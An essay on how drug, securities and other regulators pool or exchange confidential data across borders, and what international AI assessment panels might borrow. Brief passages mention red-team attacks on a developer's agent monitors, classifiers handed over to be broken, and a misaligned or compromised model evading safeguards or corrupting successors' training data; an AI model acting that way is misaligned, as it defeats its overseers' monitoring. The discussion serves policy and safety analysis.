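# How national regulators pool confidential data internationally, and what AI assessment could borrow

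## Confidential regulatory data and the evidence missing from international AI assessments

Confidential regulatory data is information that a public authority obtains from companies or other parties, under its legal powers or by agreement, and may not publish freely. Drug agencies hold unpublished trial results, bank supervisors hold loan details, and nuclear regulators hold facility plans. A *national authority*, the agency that collects such data in its own country, usually has a legal duty of secrecy. But medicines, share trades and bank failures cross borders, and over the past half century regulators in several fields have found ways to share some of this data with one another. More recently, a few authorities have begun to collect confidential reports from *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the international bodies that assess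 AI for governments still work from published sources.

### Why companies tell regulators what they keep from the public

Companies give regulators confidential data mostly because they must. A firm that wants to sell a medicine has to show the agency how it makes the drug and what went wrong in the trials, and a bank that refuses to open its books to its supervisor will soon lose its licence. Confidentiality makes this obligation easier to accept. If competitors could see everything a company filed, the company would write less down, file the legal minimum and contest every request, and the regulator would know less. Voluntary reporting depends on confidentiality even more, since a company that regrets its disclosures can stop making them.

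Confidentiality protects trade secrets, personal data and security. A manufacturing process or research plan loses much of its value once a rival has read it. When a report of a side effect includes a patient's medical history, the patient may have more to lose from disclosure than the company. The floor plan of a nuclear store or details of an unrepaired software flaw would help a thief or an attacker. Some information also stays sensitive longer than the rest. A research plan may be out of date within a year, whereas a patient's record needs protection for decades.

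AI developers can invoke all three interests. Records of what people type into a chatbot are plainly personal data. On the other two, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examined what a developer might disclose about the models it runs internally and the harm each disclosure might do. Rivals would learn something about a developer's research strategy from the share of computing power it devotes to internal use, and news of a large shift might lead them to speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, to evade them. They propose giving the public a high-level summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted outsiders.

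They also concede that a company may still fear for its reputation, because confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. Confidentiality is not meant to protect companies from embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is withholding a document to avoid embarrassment or because it contains a trade secret.

### How confidential data cross borders

Under *exchange on request*, one authority asks another for a particular file, and nobody stores anything centrally. This suits an investigator who already knows what to look for. A *pool* is a collection of data from several national authorities, kept by one body. It suits the search for patterns too faint to notice in any single country's data. Under *inspection by an international body*, the body sends its own staff to examine sites and records, so it doesn't have to rely on a government's account of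 what is there.

To illustrate the legal terms, suppose country A's securities regulator suspects an insider trade, and the broker who handled it is in country B.

B's regulator holds the broker's records but needs a *legal gateway* to send them to A. A legal gateway is a legal rule that permits an authority to pass confidential data to a named class of recipients. B's securities act, for example, might allow disclosure abroad only to foreign securities regulators. The *permitted use* is the set of purposes for which the recipient may use the data. A may use the records to build its insider-trading case but not to check the broker's taxes. *Onward sharing* occurs when a recipient passes the data to a third party, as when A's regulator gives the records to a public prosecutor. Under a rule of *originator consent*, the recipient may share data further only if the authority that supplied them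 agrees, so A would have to ask B before giving the records to the prosecutor.

An *access tier* is a group of users and the level of detail they may see. For instance, investigators at A's regulator might see the client's name, while its economists see only the trades. If the regulator later publishes the number of insider cases it pursued that year, without naming any firm or person, that number is an *aggregate output*.

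Gateways, the legal provisions that let regulators share confidential data, matter most for what follows. Lawmakers usually write them for sharing with other regulators, and an international panel of scientists is not a regulator.

### Who assesses AI for governments

An *assessment body* here means a group that reports to governments on the state of knowledge about AI. The UN General Assembly created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after their first meeting, and the UN (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

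The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's mandate. The members must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, may add shorter thematic briefs, and must keep to the non-military domain. They synthesise and analyse existing research and may consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives them no power to demand documents from companies or governments, and no procedure for receiving confidential ones.

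The members could write such a procedure themselves. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments failed to agree on detailed operating principles and left the panel to set its own rules. Those rules could not oblige anyone to supply data, however. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology companies. A developer would also hesitate to send trade secrets to a committee that includes a competitor's employees, unless those members recused themselves.

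The other assessment body, the team behind the International AI Safety Report, is outside the UN. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started the series, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, a scope narrower than the first edition's. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

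The method here is also synthesis, and this edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied reviewers, so some company knowledge may reach the writers through comments on a draft, but the writers cannot require companies to share it. Part of the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to non-public versions of classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful use, so that its staff could try to break them. The institute therefore handles confidential material while also helping to produce a report based on public evidence.

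### What the two bodies report about their evidence

It would be easy to assume that both complain of company secrecy and leave it there. Their accounts are more mixed.

Bengio and colleagues treat secrecy as one obstacle among several. They write that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. Policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test for and monitor emerging risks. But Bengio and colleagues give as much weight to gaps in the science, which no disclosure would close. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, or predict from tests before release how it will behave afterwards. Training a leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers could not repeat the work even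 with full instructions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that some disclosures are mandatory, but that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", which leaves assurance of safety largely dependent on developers' goodwill. The panel also gives seven examples of areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions, but it does not name company secrecy as a cause. The examples are productivity across the economy, the labour market, the use of AI by non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and societies.

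Company data would help fill some of these gaps but not others. The panel attributes the environmental gap to a lack of standard measurement and reporting. Figures from data centres could partly make up for this. Records of how people use chatbots might inform the entry on individuals. The labour-market question depends mostly on employment records that AI regulators do not collect. Both bodies refrain from prescribing policy, so the fact that they have not asked for access is weak evidence that they would not want it.

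Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel warns against developers assessing themselves but rests many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They reasonably ask the members to explain how they correct for this, but a panel without access to better evidence has few ways to do so. They also ask the panel to publish the evidence people submit to it, which would make access harder still because the panel could not then accept submissions in confidence.

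### Evidence that public sources lack

The first kind of missing evidence is unpublished test results. Developers commonly release a new model with a "system card", which sets out selected test results and known limitations. Readers cannot tell which tests the company ran but left out. Tests of safeguards are especially hard to see from outside, because a full account of a weakness also shows how to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues mention one case that became public, in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The number of similar exercises that have stayed private is unknown.

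Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. The editors of the AI Incident Database count a "near harm event" as an incident, while the OECD's database lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two definitions. Both public databases draw chiefly on news articles, which seldom report accidents that did not happen. Developers can keep far fuller records of failures in their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse those records unless developers share them, a point central to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The news-based data used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) also omit fixes that companies make privately.

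The incidents that do reach the databases are also unrepresentative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and lists among its limitations that media-based databases tend to overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The sample also leaves out private firms, which do not file these disclosures. This is a substantial omission because OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

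The internal use of models is harder to observe than either tests or accidents. When a company releases a model, users and journalists notice what goes wrong, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) emphasises that the public learns about internal use only when the company chooses to disclose it. Charnock and colleagues list what they would want to know: how much of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones, whether those models work without human direction for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They worry that a faulty or compromised model doing AI research could distort safety findings or corrupt its successors' training data. Internal models can also be more capable than any on sale, so an assessment of public models may be out of date.

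A fourth gap is information about training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold it, including intellectual property and model security, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. It also matters for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, but assessors cannot tell whether a developer has done this without knowing what the data contained.

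Some of this evidence now reaches authorities in confidence, under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. Regulators in older fields have long held secrets that their counterparts abroad needed, and four of their arrangements supply the main comparisons:

- **The WHO drug-safety database:** national drug agencies send reports of suspected side effects to a pool in Uppsala, Sweden.
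- **The securities regulators' memorandum:** signatories hand one another case files on request.
- **The bank data held in Basel:** supervisors pool figures on the world's largest banks at the Bank for International Settlements.
- **The safeguards information of the International Atomic Energy Agency:** states declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations.

The question to put to all four is which conditions made sharing work.

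## The WHO database of suspected drug side effects

VigiBase is the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug side effects, held in Uppsala. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in it at the end of 2025. Many contain details from patients' medical records, yet countries have been sending such reports abroad since 1968.

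### From thalidomide to Uppsala

The programme grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug prescribed for morning sickness caused limb deformities in babies. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, invited states to collect information on serious reactions systematically, especially after a medicine went on sale, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health. The database began in 1968 with ten countries. All ten already had national reporting systems, Lindquist (2010) notes in *Working together for improved safety of medicines*, so they only had to agree to pool what they were collecting.

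Ten years later the WHO handed the running of the database to Sweden. The agreement, published in the Swedish foreign ministry's treaty series as Utrikesdepartementet's *Överenskommelse med Världshälsovårdsorganisationen (WHO) om driften av en WHO-enhet för rapportering* (1978), has only eight short articles. Sweden provides the facilities, while the WHO sets policy, coordinates the participating countries and controls the output, including publications. The head of the centre must be a physician whom both sides accept. A single sentence on confidentiality requires the centre to treat the data with "the same confidence as has been applied at the WHO Headquarters". The agreement doesn't list protected fields or permitted uses, and it sets no penalty for a leak. Either side can leave at the end of any year by giving six months' notice.

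The WHO had promised to share the costs but never paid, according to Lidbeck and Markstedt's *Översyn av stiftelsen för internationell rapportering av läkemedelsbiverkningar* (1999), a review commissioned by the Swedish government. The review also found that the legal division of responsibility was unclear. The agreement put the WHO in charge of policy, but the centre had become a foundation, and Swedish law gives a foundation's board undivided responsibility for it. Sweden appointed the whole board until an amendment gave the WHO three seats from January 2002, according to the World Health Organization's *Other collaboration* (2002).

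The foundation is now called the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). Its membership had reached 178 countries by November 2023, 22 of them associates, according to the St Vincent ministry, and the UMC now puts it at over 180 countries and regions. Estimates of the number of reports vary with the date and counting method. Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues (2026), in *Global Pharmacovigilance*, give 45 million reports from 182 countries. About 3.5 million arrived in 2025, compared with 5.4 million in 2021, the first full year of COVID-19 vaccination. Roughly four in five concern medicines and the rest vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database.

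In return for their reports, members can search the whole pool, use the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's software and training, and hear early and informally about possible problems, according to the Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. A small country that contributes a few hundred reports can search tens of millions. These benefits probably explain the growth in membership better than the 1978 agreement does.

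### What the sale of dictionaries means for independence

In 1978 the centre had three employees and was funded entirely by the Swedish government. By 1999 it expected revenue of about 20 million kronor, including 1.5 million from the government. Most of the growth had come from selling products to the drug industry, mainly a dictionary of medicines. The dictionary is a by-product of pooling reports, because the centre had to index every medicine named in them to count reports by drug. In 2002 the WHO described the centre as self-financing, mainly through dictionary sales. UMC still calls itself self-funded and has about 200 staff.

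The foundation monitors medicines for harm but has drawn much of its income from the firms that make them. Lidbeck and Markstedt considered sales a suitable way to fund the work, proposed ending the subsidy, and argued that the foundation's legal form emphasized its independence.

Their view has some merit. A company buys the dictionary because it needs standard codes for drug names, and it needs them just as much after UMC has raised an alarm about one of its products. Member agencies can also search the same records, so those with enough staff might notice if UMC kept quiet about a pattern. The risk to priorities seems more serious. A centre funded by sales has a reason to concentrate on what sells, and dictionary customers do not pay for investigating a cheap, old malaria drug. Lidbeck and Markstedt recommended more work on finding signals and thought the data were underused for research.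 Their conclusions are consistent with this risk but fall well short of proving it.

### The path of one report

If a patient develops a rash two days after starting a new antibiotic, the patient, the doctor or the drug's manufacturer can report it to the national centre. Staff there review the report and send it to Uppsala, as *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes. In some countries, people can report by phone using the Med Safety App, which delivers the report straight to the national centre, according to NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. The centre can then load the report into VigiFlow, a case-management system that UMC built for national centres, and forward it from there to VigiBase.

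The report is sent in a standard electronic format called E2B, which regulators and drug companies drew up together. It has fields for the country and the type of reporter, the patient's age and sex, the dates and outcome of the reaction, and the reason for taking each drug. The reporter also marks each drug as suspected, interacting or merely taken at the same time. Romanov and colleagues count 49 fields in all.

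Two dictionaries then make reports from different countries comparable. MedDRA, a medical vocabulary, gives the reaction a "preferred term", here "Rash", and groups it with other skin disorders. UMC's own dictionary, WHODrug, identifies the medicine. Without these dictionaries, the pool would be close to useless. For example, paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug, and a computer that counted them separately would split the evidence.

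The case narrative is the reporter's free-text account of what happened. A doctor judging whether a drug caused a rash will look there first, because it may record that the patient also had measles. It is also the field most likely to identify the patient. VigiBase contains at least some narratives, since UMC lists them among the confidential items it removes from the files it supplies to customers. But how much detail UMC receives depends on the sender. EU regulators can see every field of a European report, whereas UMC receives only a defined set of fields.

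A doctor and a drug company may both report the same case. According to *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, UMC had flagged 667,322 suspected duplicates among 33.2 million reports by December 2022, or 2%. Panajotovikj and Mestres applied their own matching rule to the 42.4 million reports and removed about 7%, leaving 39.5 million. They accept that such rules discard some genuine reports and miss some duplicates, so the true number of duplicates is uncertain. Duplicates matter most for rare reactions, where three copies of one case can look like a pattern.

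### Who may see what

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) gives different users different levels of access. National centres work with the full data through a search tool called VigiLyze. Outsiders with a professional reason can license a quarterly extract, described in UMC's *VigiBase Extract Case Level*, or order a single search under the terms in UMC's *VigiBase Custom Searches*. Everyone else can see summary figures on VigiAccess, a public website that opened in 2015.

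| Users | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National centres | Full data, with tools for analysis | Membership, and regular reports in return |
| Companies, researchers, software vendors | Individual reports without narratives, medical history or laboratory tests; age groups and regions in place of ages and countries | Vetting by UMC and an annual fee |
| Doctors, pharmacists and others with a single question | Results of one search, with the same details removed | Proof of professional qualifications and, for most, a fee |
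| The public | Summary totals | None |

UMC says it withholds the country because of data protection law and agreements among the members. Those agreements partly replace originator consent. The members agreed once, for all customers, to withhold the country, so a company that buys the extract cannot single out one country's reports, and UMC does not have to ask that country's agency about every sale.

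UMC supplies a caveat document with each release. The document explains the nature and limits of the data, and its terms bind the user. Researchers who publish are also supposed to follow a study guideline. The conditions that UMC explains to customers are as much about preventing misinterpretation as about secrecy. Users may form hypotheses from the reports but should not use them to test hypotheses. They must not treat the reports as a sample of patients, like the participants in a clinical trial. UMC also warns of duplicates, reporting biases, and differences between regions and over time.

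These worries are sensible for a body whose data can start a health scare. But a caveat has little effect if a customer ignores it, and the public website has no vetting.

### The European Union's duty to send reports

Members are "asked" to send reports at least every quarter, but Article 28c of Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, to make all reports of suspected reactions in the EU promptly available to the WHO. A legal gateway would only have permitted the agency to share them. The agency has regularly transferred reports from its own database, EudraVigilance, since 2017, according to its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

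The duty covers every case but only some of the fields in each. The European Medicines Agency's *Access to EudraVigilance data* lists the levels of access. National regulators in the European Economic Area see everything, including reports from all types of studies. UMC receives a defined set of fields, chosen to comply with data protection law, from spontaneous reports and from studies that only observe patients. A regulator outside the EU can request the same fields when it is looking into a particular medicine. Because the agency uses one set of fields for both UMC and these requests, it doesn't have to negotiate what to share with a foreign authority each time.

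The agency and UMC settled the terms of transfer in an exchange of letters. They updated the terms in 2020 to match European data protection law. The terms did not change in the reviews of 2022 and 2024 or in the 2025 revision of the EudraVigilance access policy.

In an earlier version of that policy, the European Medicines Agency (2019) withholds even small clues that could identify a country. Many organisations build a country code into the number they assign to a case, so the agency shows the public a different, meaningless number. It also replaces the name of a national regulator with "EEA Regulator". It releases the same information in response to a formal request as it does unprompted, so nobody can get around the tiers by filing a request.

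### How analysts find a signal

A signal is a hint that a medicine may cause a reaction that nobody had connected with it, or had understood poorly. Analysts cannot read 3.5 million new reports a year, so they begin by looking for pairs of drug and reaction that occur together more often than expected. The expected count, E, is:

E = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

If drug and reaction had nothing to do with each other, the reaction should appear in reports on this drug about as often as in the whole database. Take an invented drug with 2,000 reports, and a reaction that appears in 50,000 of the database's 40 million. The reaction turns up in one report out of 800, so among 2,000 reports we would expect it 2.5 times. Now suppose the observed count, O, is 12. UMC's measure of the disproportion is the information component, or IC:

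IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

Here the IC is log2(12.5 / 3), or about 2.06. An IC of zero means the pair is as common as expected, and each further unit means a doubling, so 2.06 means the pair is a little over four times as common as expected.

The added halves keep very small counts from producing exaggerated scores. With one observed report and an expected count of 0.01, simple division would give a hundredfold excess. The formula gives an IC of about 1.6, roughly a threefold excess, which is more reasonable for a single report.

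An IC also needs an uncertainty interval. Analysts calculate it by treating O as a count that varies by chance around some true multiple of E, starting from the weak assumption that the multiple averages one. (Technically, O is a Poisson count and the prior for the multiple is a gamma distribution with both parameters at 0.5. Given the data, the multiple follows a gamma distribution with parameters O + 0.5 and E + 0.5.) The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting distribution, on the log2 scale. For the invented drug, it runs from 1.13 to 2.76. Analysts usually look at the lower end. If it is above zero, chance alone is a poor explanation for the excess.

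A country facing the same problem with a tenth of the reports would expect to see 1.2 cases, so it might have one.

| | Whole pool | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 40 million | 4 million |
| Reports on the drug | 2,000 | 200 |
| Reports of the reaction | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected count, E | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Observed count, O | 12 | 1 |
| IC | 2.06 | 1.00 |
| 95% interval | 1.13 to 2.76 | −2.80 to 2.64 |

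The simple ratio of observed to expected reports is similar in the pool (4.8) and the single country (4). But the country's interval runs from about a seventh of the expected rate to more than six times that rate, so its analysts could not tell a dangerous drug from a harmless one. Panajotovikj and Mestres use a related ratio and count a pair only if it has at least five reports, which would exclude the country's single report. The country would have to wait years for evidence that the pool already holds. This is the whole case for pooling in this field. It is strong for rare reactions, but a large country can detect common ones alone.

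*Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* (September 2026) examines bleeding in patients who take gemcitabine, a cancer drug, with the blood thinner warfarin. The study needed pooled data because so few people take both drugs that any single national system would have held too few useful reports. *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone* (2025) used VigiBase to look for birth defects after mothers had taken dydrogesterone, a hormone drug.

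An excess of reports could not establish whether the drug caused the harm in either case. Cancer patients can bleed for other reasons, and a woman may take dydrogesterone because her pregnancy was already at risk. The interval accounts only for chance, so a larger pool of reports can produce a very narrow interval around a biased estimate.

People therefore have to judge what the calculations cannot settle. In 1999 about 30 outside experts were helping UMC to identify and analyse new reactions. Lidbeck and Markstedt wanted to give more weight to expert judgement of whether the drug had caused the reaction. National authorities decide whether to change a label or withdraw a drug, and even when they take a signal seriously, they first need better evidence from trials or patient records.

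### Missing reports and uneven shares

Many side effects go unreported because a doctor was busy or a patient blamed the illness. If every country and every drug lost the same share of reports, the IC would change fairly little, since O and E would shrink together. But UMC warns that the loss can be greater for one drug than for another, even for the same reaction. An old drug may attract few reports because people already know its effects.

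UMC's members represent 99% of the world's population, but low- and middle-income countries supply only 15% of the data. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, Panajotovikj and Mestres attribute 43.7% of reports to the Americas, 4.1% to the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, and 1.6% to Africa.

The Egyptian Drug Authority recorded 51,285 cases in 2025. According to figures from Romanov and colleagues, the United States supplied 29.3% of the 10.3 million reports that arrived from 2023 to 2025, or about a million a year. That is about twenty times Egypt's number, from a population about three times as large. Differences in the use of medicines must explain part of this gap, but surely not all of it.

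National shares of reports also shift for reasons that have little to do with medicine. China was the third-largest source in 2017–2019, with 7.4% of reports, and the second-largest in 2020–2022. In the next three years it fell out of the top three, behind Saudi Arabia at 3.9%, while South Korea supplied 12.3%. These figures reflect how actively each country collects reports and how many it passes on, so they aren't evidence that Koreans suffer far more side effects than the Chinese.

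Poor countries submit few reports, which weakens the pool where it should be most useful. Lidbeck and Markstedt expected VigiBase to remain important for tropical disease drugs, which rich countries hardly use and therefore rarely report on. Joining the pool does not solve this by itself. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* reports a survey in which 32 of 50 respondents said their country used VigiFlow or VigiBase as its safety database. At least half did not know what proportion of the reports in the database had been analysed.

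Another weakness is delay. A country only has to send reports once a quarter, so a report may be three months old when the country sends it. UMC updates VigiBase twice a week but the licensed extract only four times a year, so a company or university could wait another three months. This is tolerable for a pattern that builds slowly but would be far too long during a mass vaccination campaign. UMC asks members to report more often than the minimum.

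### Totals without a count of people exposed

VigiBase records suspected harm from a drug but not how many people took it without trouble, so it can't be used on its own to calculate a rate of side effects, no matter how many reports it holds. A thousand reports might come from ten thousand patients or from a hundred million, and UMC says that information on global use can be hard to get.

COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 39.2% of the reports that arrived from 2020 to 2022, close to five million. Governments were giving the vaccines to a large part of humanity and urging people to report whatever happened afterwards, but somebody who saw only the total on a public website could take it for a measure of danger. Romanov and colleagues point out that a rise in reports on a drug may mean that surveillance is working or that more people are taking the drug. The European Medicines Agency tries to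 prevent the misreading by putting guidance next to the figures on its own public site and telling patients not to change their medication without asking a health professional, though neither it nor the WHO can control how the figures are used once someone copies them.

A surge of reports on one product can also distort the findings on others. Headache was the most frequent reaction in the reports of 2020–2022. If a vaccination campaign doubled the reports of the reaction in our invented example to 100,000, while the database grew to 45 million, the expected count would rise from 2.5 to 4.4 and the IC would drop from 2.06 to 1.34. A weaker signal could vanish this way even though nothing about the drug had changed. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded all reports that mentioned a COVID-19 vaccine before they looked for signals.

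### Reports from the United States after its exit from the WHO

The United States supplied 43.8% of new reports in 2017–2019 and was still the largest source in 2023–2025. It left the WHO in January 2026, and PharmTech (2026) predicted that American drug standards would move away from international ones as a result. It is unclear whether American reports still reach Uppsala. The counts by Romanov and colleagues and by Panajotovikj and Mestres end at the turn of the year, just before the exit, so they cannot show whether it interrupted reporting.

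UMC has some protection, because much of the American material is public. UMC lists the public datasets of the two US reporting systems, FAERS for medicines and VAERS for vaccines, among the contents of VigiBase. Panajotovikj and Mestres found more than half of each dataset in VigiBase, and calculated that just under a third of VigiBase's reports also appear in databases that American or Japanese authorities publish. UMC could presumably keep copying the American files without permission, but it would still need the American regulators' cooperation to get the early, informal warnings that members share with one another before they publish anything.

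## The securities regulators' agreement to share case files on request

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is an association of national agencies that regulate trading in shares and derivatives. Its members help one another with investigations under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). One regulator sends a file directly to another and IOSCO keeps no copy, so there is no shared pool of data like the one the drug agencies built.

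Before 2002, regulators shared files under agreements between pairs of agencies, a network IOSCO described as cumbersome in a 2022 release carried by Mondo Visione. About 130 regulators have now signed the memorandum, and they would need about 8,400 separate agreements to cover every pair. The older agreements remain in force, and regulators still sign new ones.

### One request, step by step

Suppose again that country A's regulator suspects an insider trade and that the broker is in country B. A writes to B's contact office. It has to set out the facts, explain what it wants and why, name the laws the trader may have broken, and pass on anything it knows about who holds the records. The standard form also has room for account numbers, a chronology, the period the documents should cover and any special precautions, for instance if the suspect does not yet know about the investigation. When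 time is short, A can telephone first and confirm in writing afterwards. A needs a fairly specific suspicion to fill in the form, so it can't really use this procedure to browse B's records.

B looks in its own files, then uses its legal powers to get the rest from banks, brokers and anyone else who may have it. It should be able to obtain enough to reconstruct every trade, including the money that moved in and out of the related bank and brokerage accounts. This includes each trade's account holder, amount, price and time, and the person and firm that handled it. If the account belongs to a company set up in B's country, B should also be able to find out who really owns or controls that company, because otherwise A might identify only a shell company.

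B can also question witnesses. Its staff normally do this under B's procedures, though A may send questions and, if B's law allows, attend. B should help even if the trade would have been legal under B's law.

A may use the file for the purpose it gave in the request and for others within the same general framework, including civil proceedings and criminal prosecution. It can therefore give the broker's records to the prosecutor of the insider trade without asking B again. A needs B's consent only for uses outside that framework, such as checking the broker's taxes. This limit seems sensible because B knows when it answers that the file may end up in court, and making A ask again at every stage would prolong cases and add little secrecy.

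A may also share the file with a self-regulatory organisation, such as an exchange that polices its own members. A must first make sure the organisation can keep the file confidential and will not use it for competitive advantage.

Confidentiality covers the request as well as the answer. B may reveal that A has asked for help only if it must do so to carry out the request, and only after consulting A. A must keep the file from outsiders unless it receives a "legally enforceable demand", such as a court order. It must then tell B before complying, and claim whatever exemptions its law offers. If the court rejects them, A hands over the file. The signatories promise only their "best efforts" to protect what they receive, so a regulator that shares a file accepts some risk that it will be disclosed in a foreign court.

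B may refuse a request that would make it break its own law or that does not follow the memorandum's terms. It may also refuse if its own country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people on the same facts, or has imposed final penalties on them, unless A can show that it is seeking a different kind of penalty. B may also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". The memorandum defines neither, so a regulator under political pressure can nearly always use these grounds to justify a refusal. If B refuses, it must give its reasons and consult A.

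### Why a non-binding document works

The memorandum creates no legal obligations, so one regulator cannot sue another for refusing a request. When a regulator orders a broker to hand over account records for a foreign regulator, its own country's securities act authorizes it both to issue the order and to send the records abroad. The broker therefore cannot defeat the order by arguing that the memorandum isn't binding. The broker also cannot use the memorandum to block the request, because it gives no such right to anyone but the signatories.

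B's laws must therefore include both a power to collect records for another regulator's case and permission to send them. Signatories declare that no secrecy law prevents this, and IOSCO checks the relevant laws before it lets them sign. Unlike with many treaties, which governments sign before changing their laws, any legal changes must come first. Regulators can then sign without parliamentary ratification, although they may have had to wait years for parliament to amend a banking act.

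A regulator can leave on 30 days' notice, but it must go on protecting the files it has received.

### How IOSCO screens applicants

An applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support each answer. Among other things, it has to show that it can obtain each kind of record and send it abroad, and that it can help even when it has no interest of its own in the case. It must also disclose any secrecy or blocking laws.

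IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how an application is then reviewed. One of seven verification teams, whose members know securities enforcement and cross-border sharing, reads the applicant's laws, questions the applicant and drafts a report. A screening group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chairs of IOSCO's board, its emerging markets committee and the signatories' monitoring group then decide. The applicant can comment during the process, which usually takes several months, and can ask the board to review a rejection.

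This is a check of laws on paper. The verifiers confirm that a regulator has the necessary powers, but not that it has the staff, the money or the will to use them. IOSCO also warns applicants that the verifiers are not experts in their legislation. A regulator with excellent laws and two investigators could pass. (International checks on tax authorities go further and look at how an office protects its files in practice.)

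Members whose laws fall short can go on a second-tier list, called Appendix B, if they commit to seeking the missing powers. They learn from the screening exactly which provisions they fail to meet, and IOSCO suggests that they use this to get their laws changed. For example, a regulator that has spent years asking its finance ministry for access to bank records could show the ministry which clauses keep the country off the main list. The screening group will also assess a draft law on request, according to IOSCO's annual report for 2024.

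### The pressure on secrecy laws

In 2005 IOSCO set a goal of having its eligible members sign the agreement or commit to signing it. It announced in January 2010 that it had succeeded, as 96% of 115 eligible members had done one or the other (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse*, 2010). But only 67 had signed, and 43 were still on the second tier, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. South Korea and Uruguay were among those that had moved up after changing their laws.

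In September 2013, when 97 of 125 eligible members had signed the agreement, IOSCO introduced sanctions that took leadership nominations, committee seats and votes away from those that had not, Markets Media reported. Full membership now requires signing. Vanuatu's regulator, for example, recently became an associate member and will have to sign to become a full member, according to Vanuatu Business Review's *VFSC achieves IOSCO Associate Membership, boosts global standing*.

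By the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible members had signed and only six remained on Appendix B. This is good evidence that the pressure worked, although tax authorities were also acting against bank secrecy in those years and some countries would probably have changed their laws anyway. Peru, which was on the second tier in an early list of 80 signatories, CFTC's *List of Signatories to the IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding*, has since signed the stricter version of the agreement described below. IOSCO counted 131 signatories in its workplan for 2026, and it welcomed Belize as the latest in May, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

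After admission, any signatory can complain that another has become less willing or less able to help. The monitoring group, to which all signatories belong, can recommend extra time, a peer review, public notice of the failure, suspension or expulsion, and the three chairs decide. Regulators are likely to be cautious about accusing a counterpart whose help they may need later. The 2002 procedure set no time limits for handling complaints. In October 2024 IOSCO introduced a Compliance Handbook that added them, along with a new group to sort complaints.

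### What the number of exchanges shows

| Year | Exchanges of information |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 56 |
| 2006 | 526 |
| 2021 | 5,532 |
| 2024 | 6,359 |

These figures come from the 2022 release and the 2024 annual report, which gives a total of about 63,000 since the start. Much of the early growth must reflect new signatories. Eight regulators had signed in the first year, making 28 possible pairs, compared with more than 8,000 now. Since 2021 the number of signatories has hardly changed but exchanges have risen by 15%, so existing signatories seem to be using the system more. The 2024 figure includes exchanges under the enhanced version of the memorandum. If the 2021 figure did not, part of the rise comes from a change in what IOSCO counts.

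The number of requests is convincing evidence that regulators find the arrangement useful, because requests are voluntary and take work to write.

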